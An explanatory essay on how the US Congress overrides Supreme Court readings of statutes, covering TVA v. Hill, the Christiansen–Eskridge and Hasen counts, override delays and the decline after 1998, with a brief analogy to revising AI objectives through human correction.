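# Legislative overrides of court rulings as a way of correcting errors, and what they suggest for revising AI objectives

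## How courts interpret statutes and legislatures respond

A legislative override is a statute that changes the rule, the result or the future effect of a court's earlier reading of a statute. Courts have to decide what legislation means when people go to law over it, and a legislature that dislikes the answer can usually rewrite the text. In the United States, where most of the research comes from, this happens more often than lawyers once assumed: Christiansen and Eskridge (2014), in *Congressional Overrides of Supreme Court Statutory Interpretation Decisions, 1967–2011*, found 286 overrides of 275 Supreme Court decisions. (Americans also speak of Congress "overriding" a president's veto, which is a different thing.)

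### Why statutes need interpreting

Legislators write statutes in general terms, before the cases arise. A well-known example, from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles. The legislators may not have thought about bicycles, or they may have disagreed about them and settled on "vehicles" because everyone could vote for it.

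A court cannot send an unclear statute back to the legislature for an answer. When a cyclist contests a fine, the judge has to decide whether a bicycle is a vehicle. In the American system, that decision can affect far more than the one fine, because lower courts must follow the interpretations of the courts above them. Once the Supreme Court has ruled on what a federal statute means, courts across the country apply that meaning in later cases, and people who never go to court plan around it. Lawyers call this a binding interpretation, and for practical purposes it becomes part of the statute.

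To change a court's interpretation of a statute, Congress has to go through the same procedure that produced the statute. A member introduces a bill, which goes to a committee responsible for the subject, and most bills die there. A bill that survives needs a majority in both the House of Representatives and the Senate. In the Senate, a minority can hold up most bills by refusing to end debate, a tactic called the filibuster, and overcoming it takes 60 of the 100 senators. If the two chambers pass different versions, they must agree on one text, often through a conference committee of members from both. The president then signs or vetoes the bill, and a veto stands unless two-thirds of each chamber vote for the bill again. Spending bills pass more easily because the government cannot run without them, so legislators sometimes attach an unrelated provision, called a rider, to one of those.

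### The correction loop

Put the court's part and the legislature's part together and they form a loop with six steps:

1. Enactment: the legislature passes a statute in general terms.
2. Dispute: a case turns up that the text does not clearly settle, and somebody sues or a prosecutor brings a charge.
3. Ruling: a court chooses a reading, which binds later cases.
4. Detection: someone with access to legislators notices the reading and objects to it.
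5. Amendment: the legislature passes a new statute that changes the rule.
6. Application: courts decide later cases under the amended text instead of the old ruling.

Whether Congress notices a ruling it may want to correct depends a good deal on who is monitoring the courts. Christiansen and Eskridge found that the Justice Department or another federal agency was noticeably involved in 70 per cent of the overrides they studied. Judges sometimes use a majority opinion or, more pointedly, a dissent to invite Congress to respond.

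The last step is easy to forget, but even a clear amendment can change nothing in a given courtroom if neither the lawyers nor the judge look at the new text. Widiss (2020) argues in *Communication Breakdown* that this happens often. The interval that matters here is therefore the correction delay, the time from an erroneous reading until behaviour follows the corrected rule. It runs from step three to the end of step six, and the president signs the amendment somewhere in the middle.

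### What counts as an override

Eskridge's 1991 study and the 2014 update both count a statute as an override if it does any of three things. It may completely reject the court's holding, much as a later court would discard a bad precedent. It may materially change the result, so that the same case would now come out differently. Or it may change only the consequences, so that the same case would come out the same way but later cases would come out differently.

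Suppose a court has ruled that a child's bicycle is a vehicle and upheld the fine. A council that then declares bicycles not to be vehicles has done the first of these things. A council that keeps bicycles within the ban but lets children ride them has done the second. A council that leaves the ban alone but starts issuing permits to cyclists has done the third, because the child had no permit and would still lose. The definition is broad, since it includes statutes that leave the court's reading in place and only provide a way around it.

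Overrides differ from overrulings and codifications. In an overruling, a court rejects an earlier decision of its own or of a lower court. An overruling usually applies at once to pending disputes, while an override usually governs only later events. In a codification, the legislature writes the court's reading into the statute, as Congress did in 1967 with a Supreme Court ruling on conscientious objectors. Statutes that respond to constitutional rulings do not count as overrides either. If the Supreme Court holds that the Constitution forbids something, Congress cannot permit it by ordinary legislation, so only a constitutional amendment or a later decision by the Court can undo the ruling.

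Congress sometimes responds to a decision without overriding it. In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled that private investors could not sue people who had aided and abetted securities fraud. The next year, Congress gave the Securities and Exchange Commission power to pursue such people but left the provisions on private suits unchanged. Christiansen and Eskridge class the 1995 law as a response to the decision and leave it out of their count of overrides.

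They also separate two kinds of override by what their supporters said they were doing. In a restorative override, the legislature says that the court misread the statute and reinstates what it takes to be the original meaning. The most famous example is the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which undid a group of rulings on workplace discrimination. In an updating override, the legislature changes policy for new circumstances without saying the court was wrong. The large majority of overrides are updating ones, some passed decades after the ruling, so overrides as a whole should not be read as a record of corrected mistakes.

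### Why courts keep readings they doubt

A court can overrule a reading of a statute that it comes to regret, but American courts are reluctant to do so. *Stare decisis* is the general principle that courts stand by their earlier decisions. Statutory stare decisis is the especially strong presumption that they keep their past readings of statutes, because the legislature can change the statutes.

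Baseball is an odd example. The Supreme Court exempted the professional sport from the antitrust laws in 1922 and again in 1953, but refused to exempt other sports. When the player Curt Flood challenged the exemption, the Court conceded in *Flood v. Kuhn* (1972) that it was an "established aberration" but kept it, reasoning that Congress had acquiesced. Justice Harry Blackmun's opinion treated Congress's failure to legislate as "positive inaction", according to *Flood v. Kuhn*, a summary from the Society for American Baseball Research.

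In *Kimble et al. v. Marvel Entertainment, LLC* (2015), the Supreme Court declined Stephen Kimble's request to overrule *Brulotte v. Thys*, a 1964 decision that bars a patent holder from collecting royalties on sales made after the patent expires. Kimble had sold Marvel a patent on a Spider-Man toy for a lump sum and a 3 per cent royalty with no end date, and Marvel later came across *Brulotte*. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a precedent carries "enhanced force" when it interprets a statute, since its critics can "take their objections across the street" to Congress.

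Three justices dissented. Samuel Alito called *Brulotte* baseless and damaging and doubted that Congress would fix it, writing that "passing legislation is no easy task."

The super-strong presumption against overruling statutory precedents assumes that Congress notices bad readings and is able to act on them, so that its silence means something like consent. But a single indifferent committee chair can keep Congress silent, so silence doesn't show that most legislators agree with a reading. There is still a decent case for the presumption, because people sign contracts relying on settled readings, and a court that keeps changing its mind makes planning difficult. However, Christiansen and Eskridge state that the presumption depends on a robust override process, and they find that overrides declined sharply after 1998. If they are right, courts have been declining to correct their own misreadings,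 which would be quicker, out of respect for a legislative process that corrects them less often than it used to.

### Conversation or contest

Widiss describes the interaction between courts and Congress as an ongoing "conversation". The court explains how it understands the statute, Congress amends the statute if it disagrees, and new cases continue the exchange. Overrides that update a statute fit this description rather well, since they tend to attract bipartisan support and courts often ask for them.

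Others see a contest over policy, in which judges and legislators want different things and act in turn, and the outcome depends on who can still act. On this view, a Congress too divided to legislate gives the Court the final say, as the legal scholar Richard Hasen argued in a 2013 study of the decline in overrides. Restorative overrides look more like this kind of contest, and many of them now divide Congress along party lines.

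Neither view fits the whole record, but they differ on what counts as an error. If courts and legislatures are in a conversation, a court can get wrong what the legislature meant. In the contest view, "error" may mean only that today's Congress wants a different policy, possibly one that the Congress that passed the statute would have voted down.

### One ruling, two overrides: TVA v. Hill

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation, began building the Tellico Dam in 1967. In 1973 a zoologist found a previously unknown three-inch fish, the snail darter, in the stretch of river that the reservoir would flood. Four months later Congress passed the Endangered Species Act. Section 7 required federal agencies to make sure that "actions authorized, funded, or carried out by them" did not jeopardise an endangered species or destroy its critical habitat.

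Congress made the law strict deliberately. The Senate's bill required agencies to protect species only as far as was practicable, the House bill had no such exception, and the conference committee adopted the House wording. But nobody had discussed the case of a dam that was already half built.

Opponents of the dam sued in February 1976, when it was about 80 per cent complete. The trial judge refused to stop it. An appeals court did stop it, in January 1977, and the case reached the Supreme Court as *TVA v. Hill* (1978). A good deal turned on the word "actions". For six justices, closing the gates was plainly an action that a federal agency would carry out, so the Act forbade it, although Congress had spent more than $100 million on the project and was still voting money for it. The appropriations committees had written in their reports that the Act did not apply to Tellico. The majority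 answered that remarks in a committee report do not amend a statute. (Six years earlier, in *Flood*, the Court had been willing to draw a conclusion from Congress doing nothing at all. The legal questions were different, but the contrast is awkward.)

Justice Lewis Powell, in dissent, read "actions" to mean those an agency is still deciding whether to take, and thought the majority's result absurd. He had "little doubt" that Congress would amend the Act, and expected no lasting harm if it did so quickly.

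Congress moved quickly after the Court ruled in June 1978. *The Flooding of an American Canaan* (Dingle, 1981) recounts that the Senate passed an amendment on 19 July by 94 votes to 3. The House passed a similar bill in October by 384 to 12. The amendment set up a seven-member committee, drawn mostly from the top of the federal government, rather than exempting the dam itself. The committee could exempt a project if at least five members agreed that there was no reasonable alternative and that the project's benefits clearly outweighed those of the alternatives. Tellico got an expedited hearing, and in January 1979 the committee unanimously refused to exempt it. One member, the economist Charles Schultze, remarked that the project was 95 per cent complete and still not worth the cost of finishing.

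Senator Howard Baker of Tennessee, who had co-sponsored the amendment, now proposed to abolish the committee and exempt the dam. The exemption finally passed as a rider to a spending bill. According to *Tellico Dam* (1979), a vote record from the League of Conservation Voters (LCV), a campaign group that opposed the exemption, the House adopted the language by voice vote, without debate and without most members knowing about it. The Senate first removed it by 53 to 45, according to LCV's *Endangered Species* (1979), but accepted it in September by 48 to 44. President Carter signed the bill, and TVA closed the dam's gates in November 1979.

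On the three-part definition, the 1978 amendment seems to have changed only the consequences of the ruling. The same lawsuit would still have stopped the dam, but agencies could now apply to the Endangered Species Committee for an exemption. The 1979 rider changed the result for only one dam. Neither statute replaced the Court's reading, and Dingle concludes that *Hill* remained the controlling interpretation of section 7. The committee also still exists. It granted exemptions in 1979 and 1992, and on 31 March 2026 it exempted oil and gas activities in the Gulf on grounds of national security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026).

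It is hard to say which of these decisions was wrong. Powell thought it was the ruling. Dingle thought the Court and the committee had both judged soundly and that Congress's final decision was the mistake. The process left that decision to whoever could assemble a majority for a spending bill, and winning the vote did not show who was right.

The case also rested on a factual premise that later looked doubtful, a kind of mistake that amending the statute's text does not catch. Everyone involved accepted that the reservoir would wipe out the known population of snail darters or their habitat. Conservationists moved the fish to other rivers, where they recovered well enough to come off the endangered list in 2022. Smithsonian magazine's *A Tiny, ‘Endangered’ Fish Delayed a Dam’s Construction in the 1970s* reports on a later genetic study concluding that the snail darter was never a separate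 species, though it might still have qualified for protection as a subspecies or a distinct population.

The appeals court made correction easier by issuing an injunction that kept the valley dry for almost three years. It described its job as preserving the status quo while the politicians considered the alternatives. Congress could make two attempts at the problem because nothing irreversible happened in between. After November 1979 the valley was under water, including the sites of old Cherokee towns.

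Developers of AI systems have a drafting problem much like the one Congress had in 1973. They must state an objective in general words, and the system will then act in cases they did not foresee. The override loop suggests that people could watch how the system applies the objective and amend the wording when the results are wrong. Whether that is good enough depends on how reliably overrides work in law, and on how much damage a bad reading can do before the amendment takes effect.

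## How often and how quickly Congress overrides the Supreme Court

Overrides are hard to count because Congress often amends a statute without naming the ruling it displaces. Researchers who searched different sources disagree about whether overrides began to collapse in the 1990s or reached their highest level on record that decade. They agree that Congress overrode the Supreme Court much less often after the late 1990s. Even when overrides were most common, most of the Court's interpretations of statutes were never overridden.

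### Two ways of counting

In a 1991 study, William Eskridge counted 121 Supreme Court decisions that Congress had overridden between 1967 and 1990. He and his research assistants searched committee reports, which House and Senate committees publish to explain their bills, for every reference to a Supreme Court reading of a statute. They counted a decision as overridden only if the text of the final law changed the legal rule or the result, and they excluded decisions that merely applied an earlier one.

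Committee reports have since become a worse guide. As Nourse (2014), in *Overrides*, points out, bills increasingly bypass committees altogether, so a search confined to the reports will miss some of what Congress does. Christiansen and Eskridge therefore added a second search. They looked up the later history of every Supreme Court decision from the mid-1960s to 2010 on Westlaw, a commercial legal database that flags cases as "superseded by statute". About half of the flags led to something other than an override. The rest supplied most of the overrides they found after 1990, and many earlier ones that the original study had missed. That is how they arrived at 286 overrides of 275 decisions for 1967–2011. (The totals differ because Congress sometimes overrides the same decision twice, as it did with the snail darter.)

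The study found 68 overrides in the 1970s, 75 in the 1980s, 104 in the 1990s and 28 in the 2000s. The few others presumably date from the years at either end of the study period.

Hasen (2013), in *End of the Dialogue?*, extended the 1991 count using committee reports and got very different results for the 1990s. The table gives the average number of overrides per two-year Congress. The figures in the bottom row are the decade totals divided by five, and the periods match only roughly.

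| Where the researchers looked | 1970s and 1980s | 1990s | 2000s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee reports | 12 (1975–1990) | 5.8 (1991–2000) | 2.8 (2001–2012) |
| Committee reports and citation histories | 14.3 (1970–1989) | 20.8 (1990–1999) | 5.6 (2000–2009) |

Christiansen and Eskridge call the 1990s the "golden age" of overrides, and they count 86 decisions overridden in the four Congresses from 1991 to 1998. But one large law can greatly raise a Congress's total. Two laws account for 26 of the 86, with 12 from the Civil Rights Act of 1991 and 14 from the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996, which made it harder for prisoners to challenge their convictions in federal court. Over the whole study, 166 statutes account for all 286 overrides, and 120 of those statutes dealt with a single decision.

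The two methods also find different kinds of override. According to a comparison posted on Election Law Blog, Hasen's search found 73 per cent of the overrides that Christiansen and Eskridge class as restorative but only 18 per cent of the others. This is probably because a committee that thinks the Court has misread a statute will usually criticize the ruling in its report, whereas people rewriting all of bankruptcy law may displace several old rulings without discussing them.

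### Conscious and unconscious overrides

Buatti and Hasen, in *Response* (2015), argue that overrides Congress did not discuss should not count. They say that if the point is to study a dialogue between Congress and the Court, Congress has to know it is responding, and they compare the other cases to talking in one's sleep. Eskridge's 1991 definition had already excluded statutes whose legislative history showed no focus on judicial decisions.

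Christiansen, Eskridge and Thypin-Bermeo, in *The Conscious Congress* (2015), reply that courts and agencies have to obey an override whatever Congress was thinking. They also doubt that a committee report's silence about the Court proves much, because a sponsor may avoid mentioning the Court to keep from stirring up opposition. In 1995 Congress passed a provision entitled "Reversal of Adams Fruit Company, Inc. v. Barrett", but the committee reports contain no analysis of the decision.

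Christiansen and Eskridge then recounted using criteria close to their opponents'. For the years after the Civil Rights Act of 1991, they found 62 overrides where a committee report had analysed the decision. Hasen's original list for the same years had 35. Buatti and Hasen later used the newer study to add 25 overrides to their own list, which closes most of the gap. Even on this narrow count, the three Congresses from 1993 to 1998 averaged nearly thirteen overrides each. So Christiansen and Eskridge seem to be right that the collapse came after 1998, not in 1991. Buatti and Hasen still find a marked decline, steepest in the Obama years.

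Buatti and Hasen have a point in preferring a narrower definition, though, at least for anyone interested in how errors get corrected. If Congress displaces a ruling without noticing it, the law has changed but nobody has detected a mistake. The broad count is therefore a poor measure of how well Congress monitors the Court's readings, though it is a good measure of how long they last. Christiansen and Eskridge report that updating overrides fell much more sharply after 1998 than restorative ones did, so the drop from 104 to 28 probably overstates how much error correction was lost.

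### How long an override takes

For all overrides in Christiansen and Eskridge's study, the mean time between the Court's decision and the override was 11.39 years and the median was 4.64. The mean is much higher because Congress occasionally overrides a very old decision. The Class Action Fairness Act of 2005, for instance, overrode decisions from 1806 and 1889. Those two decisions alone raise the mean for the 2000s from about ten years to nearly 21.

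The median time from decision to override is a better guide to the typical case than the mean. It rose from 3.81 years in the 1970s to 4.44 in the 1980s, 4.69 in the 1990s and 7.84 in the 2000s, though the last figure rests on only 28 overrides. Congress is quicker when it thinks the Court has made a mistake. For overrides meant mainly to correct a bad interpretation, the mean was four years and the median just under two and a half. Eight of the twelve decisions that the Civil Rights Act of 1991 overrode were less than two and a half years old.

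These figures make Congress seem fairly prompt partly because they cover only the rulings it did override, leaving out those that legislators dislike but never manage to change. If Congress corrected one bad ruling in ten within two years and never touched the other nine, the median delay would still be no more than two years. Roll Call's *In Congress, a bipartisan annoyance with the Supreme Court* (2026) describes one case that the figures omit. Starting in 2010, the Court made a series of decisions that narrowed what can be patented. For nearly a decade, groups of lawmakers from both parties have been introducing bills to adjust the rules, but every attempt has stalled.

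The measurement also stops when the override becomes law, partway through the correction delay. Christiansen and Eskridge collected one figure that gives some idea of how long the remaining delay can last. Among the overrides that Westlaw flagged, the first court decision or agency document to report the change came, on average, just under six years after Congress acted. For overrides since 1987, the average was just under four years. Some of this lag is harmless, because it may have taken that long for a relevant dispute to come up. But it shows how slowly news of an override can reach the tools lawyers use. In 2009 Congress overrode a well-known decision that had kept the Food and Drug Administration from regulating tobacco, and in mid-2014 Westlaw still had not marked the case as superseded.

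### How many rulings Congress leaves alone

Judging how reliable overrides are requires knowing how many rulings Congress could have overridden. Uribe, Spriggs and Hansford provide the closest available count in *The Influence of Congressional Preferences on Legislative Overrides of Supreme Court Decisions* (2014). They followed all 5,484 Supreme Court decisions from 1946 to 1990 and found 197 overrides, or 3.6 per cent.

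That percentage needs adjusting because Uribe and colleagues include constitutional decisions, which accounted for 31 of the 197 overrides. They do not say how many of the 5,484 decisions interpreted statutes. If half did, Congress overrode about 6 per cent of those; if only a third did, about 9 per cent. The true share is probably somewhat higher, since this study also relied on committee reports and Congress had had little time to respond to decisions from the late 1980s. Still, on any of these assumptions, Congress left around nine in ten of the Court's readings of statutes in place.

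Congress could presumably accept most of the surviving rulings, so they shouldn't all be treated as uncorrected errors. The ideal denominator would be the rulings that legislators wanted to change. Nobody has a list of those, but Uribe and colleagues offer a rough substitute. They place each ruling on a left–right scale, along with the veto players, the politicians whose agreement a new law would need. If a ruling lies between the leftmost and rightmost veto players, any change would make at least one of them worse off, and that person will block it. This range is called the gridlock interval. If a ruling lies outside it, all the veto players would prefer to move the ruling in the same direction.

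Uribe and colleagues counted each decision once for every year it had been on the books, for a total of 115,033 observations. In just under half of these, the ruling lay outside the gridlock interval. If passing laws took no effort, we would expect Congress to have overridden all of those rulings. Even if all 197 overrides came from this group, Congress overrode about one in 290 of these rulings per year.

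The scale is crude because it places each ruling according to the general ideology of the median justice in the majority, so a technical tax case may look far more objectionable than any legislator found it. Even so, the gap is too wide for veto players alone to explain. Many rulings probably survive because nobody in Congress has the time or interest to deal with them.

Nourse expects that the share of statutory rulings that Congress overrides would drop dramatically if researchers included those from all the federal courts. The Supreme Court chooses its own cases and tends to take important ones, which legislators and the public are likely to notice. Lindquist and Yalof (2001), in *Congressional responses to federal circuit court decisions*, likewise found that Congress responds to the appeals courts only with "limited frequency".

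A simple study of waiting times assumes that Congress will eventually override every ruling. Hettinger and Zorn (2005), in *Explaining the Incidence and Timing of Congressional Responses to the U.S. Supreme Court*, allowed for the possibility that most rulings will never be overridden, and examined whether an override happens separately from when it happens. They found that features of the individual case had an important influence on whether Congress acted, while the timing depended mainly on the politics of Congress and the Court. Uribe and colleagues also cite them for the finding that an override becomes less likely as a ruling ages. A misreading that Congress overlooks in the first few years therefore becomes more likely to be forgotten, unless someone later decides to rewrite that whole area of law.

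### Why overrides fell after 1998

Part of the fall might reflect a delay in recording overrides. Westlaw flags most overrides only after later court decisions or agency documents mention them, so the newest ones take time to show up. Christiansen and Eskridge concluded that a few more would surface, but far too few to bring the count back to its earlier level. For overrides since 1987, nearly three-quarters of the flags had appeared within five years. Even if their search had missed a quarter of the overrides in the 2000s, the true figure would be about 37, compared with 104 in the decade before.

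A smaller workload does not explain the decline in overrides either. The Supreme Court was deciding fewer statutory cases, but Hasen found that overrides fell much faster than cases did. Congress was also passing fewer laws, but the number of laws passed is a poor predictor of overrides. In Christiansen and Eskridge's study, the Congress of 1995–96 passed the fewest laws and overrode the most decisions.

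Christiansen and Eskridge suspected that the impeachment of President Clinton in 1998 had worn out the House Judiciary Committee. Most overrides begin as bills in that committee or its Senate counterpart. They counted how many bills each committee received, how many it sent to the full chamber, and how many of those became law. But the House committee was more productive after the impeachment than before, and the Senate committee had been getting fewer of its bills enacted since about 1992, before the busiest years for overrides. Staff numbers didn't match the pattern of overrides any better. Congress hired heavily in the mid-1970s, just as overrides rose sharply, but staffing was flat or falling in the 1990s.

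They concluded that the simple version of the committee theory fails, and their evidence supports that conclusion. However, a count of bills gives a minor technical fix the same weight as a complete revision of the bankruptcy code. A committee could keep producing many small bills after it had lost the people or the political trust needed for a large one.

The main dispute is about polarization. In SCOTUSblog's *Scholarship highlight* (2013), Hasen linked the decline in overrides to the disappearance of moderates from Congress, especially moderate Republicans. When the parties have little in common, they can't join forces against a ruling, so an override has to wait until one party controls nearly all of the government. Hasen's examples are the Military Commissions Act of 2006, in which Republicans reversed a ruling on detainees' rights, and the Lilly Ledbetter Fair Pay Act of 2009, in which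 Democrats reversed one on the deadline for suing over unequal pay.

The 1990s do not fit this theory, because overrides peaked in the middle of the decade while polarization was rising steeply. The Congress that overrode the most decisions was also the one whose fight with President Clinton shut down the government in 1995. Christiansen and colleagues plotted five measures of polarization against the number of overrides and saw no clear relationship for any of them. They add that partisan conflict should reduce high-profile restorative overrides the most, but the decline was mainly in routine updating ones.

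Buatti and Hasen answer that two moderate presidents, George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton, made up for the polarization in Congress. Christiansen and Eskridge had already explained the boom in a similar way, saying that both presidents were willing to make deals with the other party on subjects such as civil rights, immigration and prisoners' rights. This is plausible, but it makes the theory about whether leaders will bargain, which party voting scores only partly measure.

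Christiansen and Eskridge favor explaining the drop in overrides by a change in what Congress worked on. They took a list of major laws compiled by the political scientist David Mayhew and sorted it by how much each law involved the courts. The Congress of 2001–02 passed more major laws than the one of 1995–96 but very few overrides, because it was busy with terrorism, tax cuts and trade. Courts have little to do with most of those subjects, so there were few rulings to override. The PATRIOT Act of 2001 and the Military Commissions Act, two of the most important laws of the period, contained one override between them. Overrides came back when Congress returned to subjects that courts deal with every day. Four such laws, on class actions, voting rights, disability and equal pay, passed between 2005 and 2009 and contained twelve overrides.

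The agenda theory fits the numbers better than polarization does, but it doesn't explain why the agenda changed. The attacks of September 2001 are part of the reason. But rewriting a whole field of law also takes long negotiations between the parties, and leaders who expect those to fail will spend the time on something else. Christiansen and colleagues accept that a lack of moderates makes large reforms harder, so some of what they attribute to the agenda may be an indirect effect of polarization.

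In Nourse's account, Congress overrides a ruling only if the ruling gets its attention and a proposal then wins enough votes from both parties to survive a filibuster. She also mentions another possible obstacle, though she admits that her evidence is only anecdotal. A Senate staffer told her that some members elected after 2000 had come to "destroy the institution". A single determined senator can hold up even a technical correction that neither party opposes, and measures of the distance between the parties would not show this.

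### Overrides since 2011

Both sides agree that overrides became rarer after Republicans took control of the House in 2011. Christiansen and colleagues concede that overrides then fell "to almost none", and that partisanship may have reached a tipping point. Buatti and Hasen found that the decline continued through 2014. Their counts stop there, so any account of later years has to rely on individual laws.

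Congress has overridden the Supreme Court at least twice since the Ledbetter Act of 2009, which Roll Call described in July 2026 as the last law passed in direct response to a Supreme Court ruling. Christiansen and colleagues list an override from 2010, when a provision in the Dodd-Frank Act, a huge law on financial regulation, reversed a decision about the deadline for suing over retaliation under the False Claims Act. They also mention a 2014 bill to override *Paroline v. United States*, which had limited how much a victim of child pornography could recover from any one person who possessed the images. Congress passed a version of that override in December 2018, a little over four and a half years after the ruling. The law requires each such defendant to pay at least $3,000.

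Congress passed two more such laws in 2022. The Supreme Court had read the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 as making most employees' arbitration agreements enforceable. In March 2022, Congress allowed people who allege sexual harassment or assault to go to court even if they had signed such an agreement. In December, it passed the Pregnant Workers Fairness Act as part of a spending bill. In *Young v. United Parcel Service* (2015), the Court had held that existing law entitled pregnant workers to adjustments at work only in some circumstances, depending largely on how the employer treated other workers. The act requires employers to provide reasonable accommodation unless doing so would cause them undue hardship.

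Both of the 2022 laws seem to meet the three-part definition of an override. The arbitration law changes the consequences of the Court's rulings for one group of people, and the pregnancy law would probably change the result in *Young* itself. Roll Call may have used a narrower definition, since neither law was aimed at a particular decision as openly as the Ledbetter Act was. A full search of citation histories would probably find more overrides, as it did for the 1990s, but it would have to find a great many to bring the rate close to that decade's ten a year.

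Buatti and Hasen predicted that conscious overrides would come in spurts whenever one party controlled both Congress and the presidency. Republicans controlled both in mid-2026, but the analysts Roll Call interviewed expected Congress not to respond to the Court's rulings that term. One of them, the law professor Aziz Huq, said the White House had done little to push Congress to respond. This counts somewhat against the prediction, although a Republican Congress may have fewer complaints about a Court with a conservative majority.

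Frost wrote in *Academic highlight* (2014) that it remains in dispute whether the decline is permanent or temporary. Christiansen and Eskridge expected overrides to recover once enough old statutes needed updating, and they proposed *Vance v. Ball State University* (2013) as a test. The ruling had narrowed the protection against harassment at work, and Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's dissent asked Congress to correct it. It looked like the kind of decision that Congress overrides. They wrote that if it still stood at the end of the decade, that would support the view that the downturn was lasting. Thirteen years after the ruling, Congress has not overridden it. This is only one case, though they chose it in advance.

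## Which rulings get corrected, and for whom

Congress corrects a misreading only if it hurts someone who notices it and can get Congress to act, so the few rulings it overrides are not a random sample. The federal government is by far the best placed to do both. Civil rights groups have also done well, while prisoners have gained almost nothing.

### From a lost case to a new law

An override starts when someone loses a case, or sees someone else lose one that affects them. They then have to work out what the ruling means, organize, and find a member of Congress to sponsor a bill. The bill has to get past the veto players. If any step fails, the ruling stands, however badly the court read the statute.

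The losing side in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984) did all of this in about four years. Plutonium had contaminated Karen Silkwood, who worked for a nuclear company, and her father sued. The Court held, by five votes to four, that federal law on atomic energy did not stop a state from making the company pay punitive damages. The industry was almost certain to notice the ruling, because its trade association had filed a brief in the case. The Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Court, had filed one on the same side. Christiansen and Eskridge describe the government as a powerful ally in the industry's campaign for an override, which Congress passed in 1988.

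Rich and well-organized groups can still fail at the later steps if equally strong groups oppose them. The Supreme Court hears cases about ERISA, the federal pension law of 1974, more often than cases about most other statutes. Christiansen and Eskridge consider the case law on it impractical and inconsistent, yet Congress has done nothing to improve it. They suspect that the banks and unions with a stake in the law are evenly matched, and that no legislator has wanted to take on such a dull subject.

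The stalled bills on what can be patented have always had sponsors in both parties. The best known is the Patent Eligibility Restoration Act, which would let more kinds of invention qualify. Many biotechnology companies want this, but many software companies, which are often sued over patents, do not. The bills also differ from past overrides on intellectual property, which more often reduced owners' rights than extended them.

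Legislators' own politics matter too, although researchers had trouble showing it. Hettinger and Zorn found no link between overrides and political differences between Congress and the Court, but Uribe and colleagues, who followed many more decisions, did. For rulings outside the gridlock interval, the further a ruling lay from the nearest veto player, the more likely Congress was to override it. They attribute this to limited time, which legislators spend on the rulings they dislike most. They also found that Congress does not hold back when the current Court would probably reject the new law.

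Dislike of a ruling is clearly not enough to get it overridden, though, since in any given year Congress overrides only a tiny fraction of the rulings outside the interval. An override also depends on who brings the ruling to Congress and how hard they push.

### What overridden rulings have in common

Christiansen and Eskridge compared the overridden decisions in their study with other decisions of the Court. The table shows how common each feature was in the two groups. The comparison group varies by row because they drew on several sets of cases.

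| Feature of the decision | Overridden decisions | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 28% | 35% |
| Closely divided (at most six justices in the majority) | 49% | 40% |
| Federal government's reading won | about 50% | almost 70% |
| Relied on the "plain meaning" of the text | over 67% | just under 60% |
| Relied on consistency within the statute | over 40% | about 10% |
| Relied on consistency across all federal statutes | just under 25% | about 8% |
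| Majority or concurring opinion invited an override | about 20% | about 2% |

Two of these are easy to explain. Legislators can see from a dissent that the losing side had a respectable argument. When the government loses, it has lawyers, draftsmen and regular contact with congressional committees to help it seek an override. Both features are more common among restorative overrides, where 63 per cent of the decisions were closely divided and the government was the main loser in nearly 60 per cent.

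The gap is surprisingly large in the two rows on consistency, which cover cases where the Court reasoned that Congress uses a word the same way throughout a statute or throughout federal law. Christiansen and Eskridge argue that Congress does not draft that way and probably could not. If they are right, this reasoning will often produce a meaning that nobody in Congress had in mind. But judges may also rely on it when they lack better evidence, in which case it is mostly a sign of a hard case. Overridden decisions also relied more than usual on legislative history, the statute's purpose and precedent, which gives the second explanation some support.

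The direction of the ruling also matters. The Court tends to read regulatory statutes narrowly, and Congress tends to respond by widening them. Tax and intellectual property are the main exceptions.

Overridden decisions attracted, on average, as many amicus briefs (briefs filed by outside groups) as other decisions. Both averaged 3.5 once Christiansen and Eskridge had adjusted for the growth in such briefs over time. This counts against the idea that Congress simply responds to the amount of interest in a case, and who lost seems to matter more.

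They say that a ruling is vastly more likely than average to be overridden if it comes from a divided Court, rejects an agency's view, relies on textual consistency, narrows regulation and comes with an invitation to Congress, though they don't claim that any of these features causes an override. Their test case, *Vance v. Ball State University*, had all five and still stands.

### Invitations and routine monitoring

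Judges cannot ethically call a committee chair to say that a statute needs fixing, but they can say so in a published opinion. This gives a losing party without lobbyists some chance of being heard.

An explicit invitation to override, from the majority or a concurring justice, was about ten times as common in overridden decisions as in the others. If Congress overrides 6 to 9 per cent of statutory rulings, as it appears to have done in 1946–1990, a ruling with an invitation has a 40 to 50 per cent chance of being overridden, because its odds are ten times higher. The figures come from different periods and samples, so this is only a rough guide to the size of the effect.

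Dissents seem to affect how quickly Congress overrides a ruling. When a dissenting justice strongly urged Congress to act, the median override came after a year and a half, compared with five years otherwise. However, there were only 25 such dissents, and the difference in average times fell just short of statistical significance.

It is harder to tell whether invitations change what Congress does. Christiansen and Eskridge report that a 1999 study by Lori Hausegger and Lawrence Baum found the Court most likely to issue an invitation when the case has drawn many amicus briefs, when it holds little interest for the justices, or when some of the majority dislike the result they have reached. The first situation suggests that invitations partly follow existing interest. In the other two, the justices may be handing over a problem that they don't want or feel unable to solve.

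Pablo Spiller and Emerson Tiller offered a more strategic explanation in 1996. Judges care about legal method as well as results, and sometimes the method they favor leads to a result they dislike. By inviting an override, they can keep the method and let Congress change the result. *TVA v. Hill* could be read this way, since the majority insisted on the plain words of the statute and left Congress to decide what to do about the dam.

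Another channel, the statutory housekeeping project, deals with smaller, technical faults in statutes, such as gaps and ambiguous phrases. Robert Katzmann, a political scientist who later became a federal appeals judge, helped create it. Federal appeals courts send opinions that reveal these faults to Congress, including the lawyers who draft its bills, but do not lobby for a particular answer. Congress can therefore learn of a problem even when the losing party has no influence, and it hears about appeals court rulings it would otherwise seldom notice. But somebody in Congress still has to find time for a bill, and the project is of little use where people disagree about what the statute should do.

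The House and Senate tax committees are powerful and follow the Court's tax decisions closely. In *Judicial Decisions as Legislation*, Staudt, Lindstädt and O'Connor (2007) examined how Congress responded to the Court's tax cases from 1954 to 2005 and found that it was nearly as likely to codify a decision as to override it. They conclude that legislators routinely review these decisions and often regard them as useful contributions to policy.

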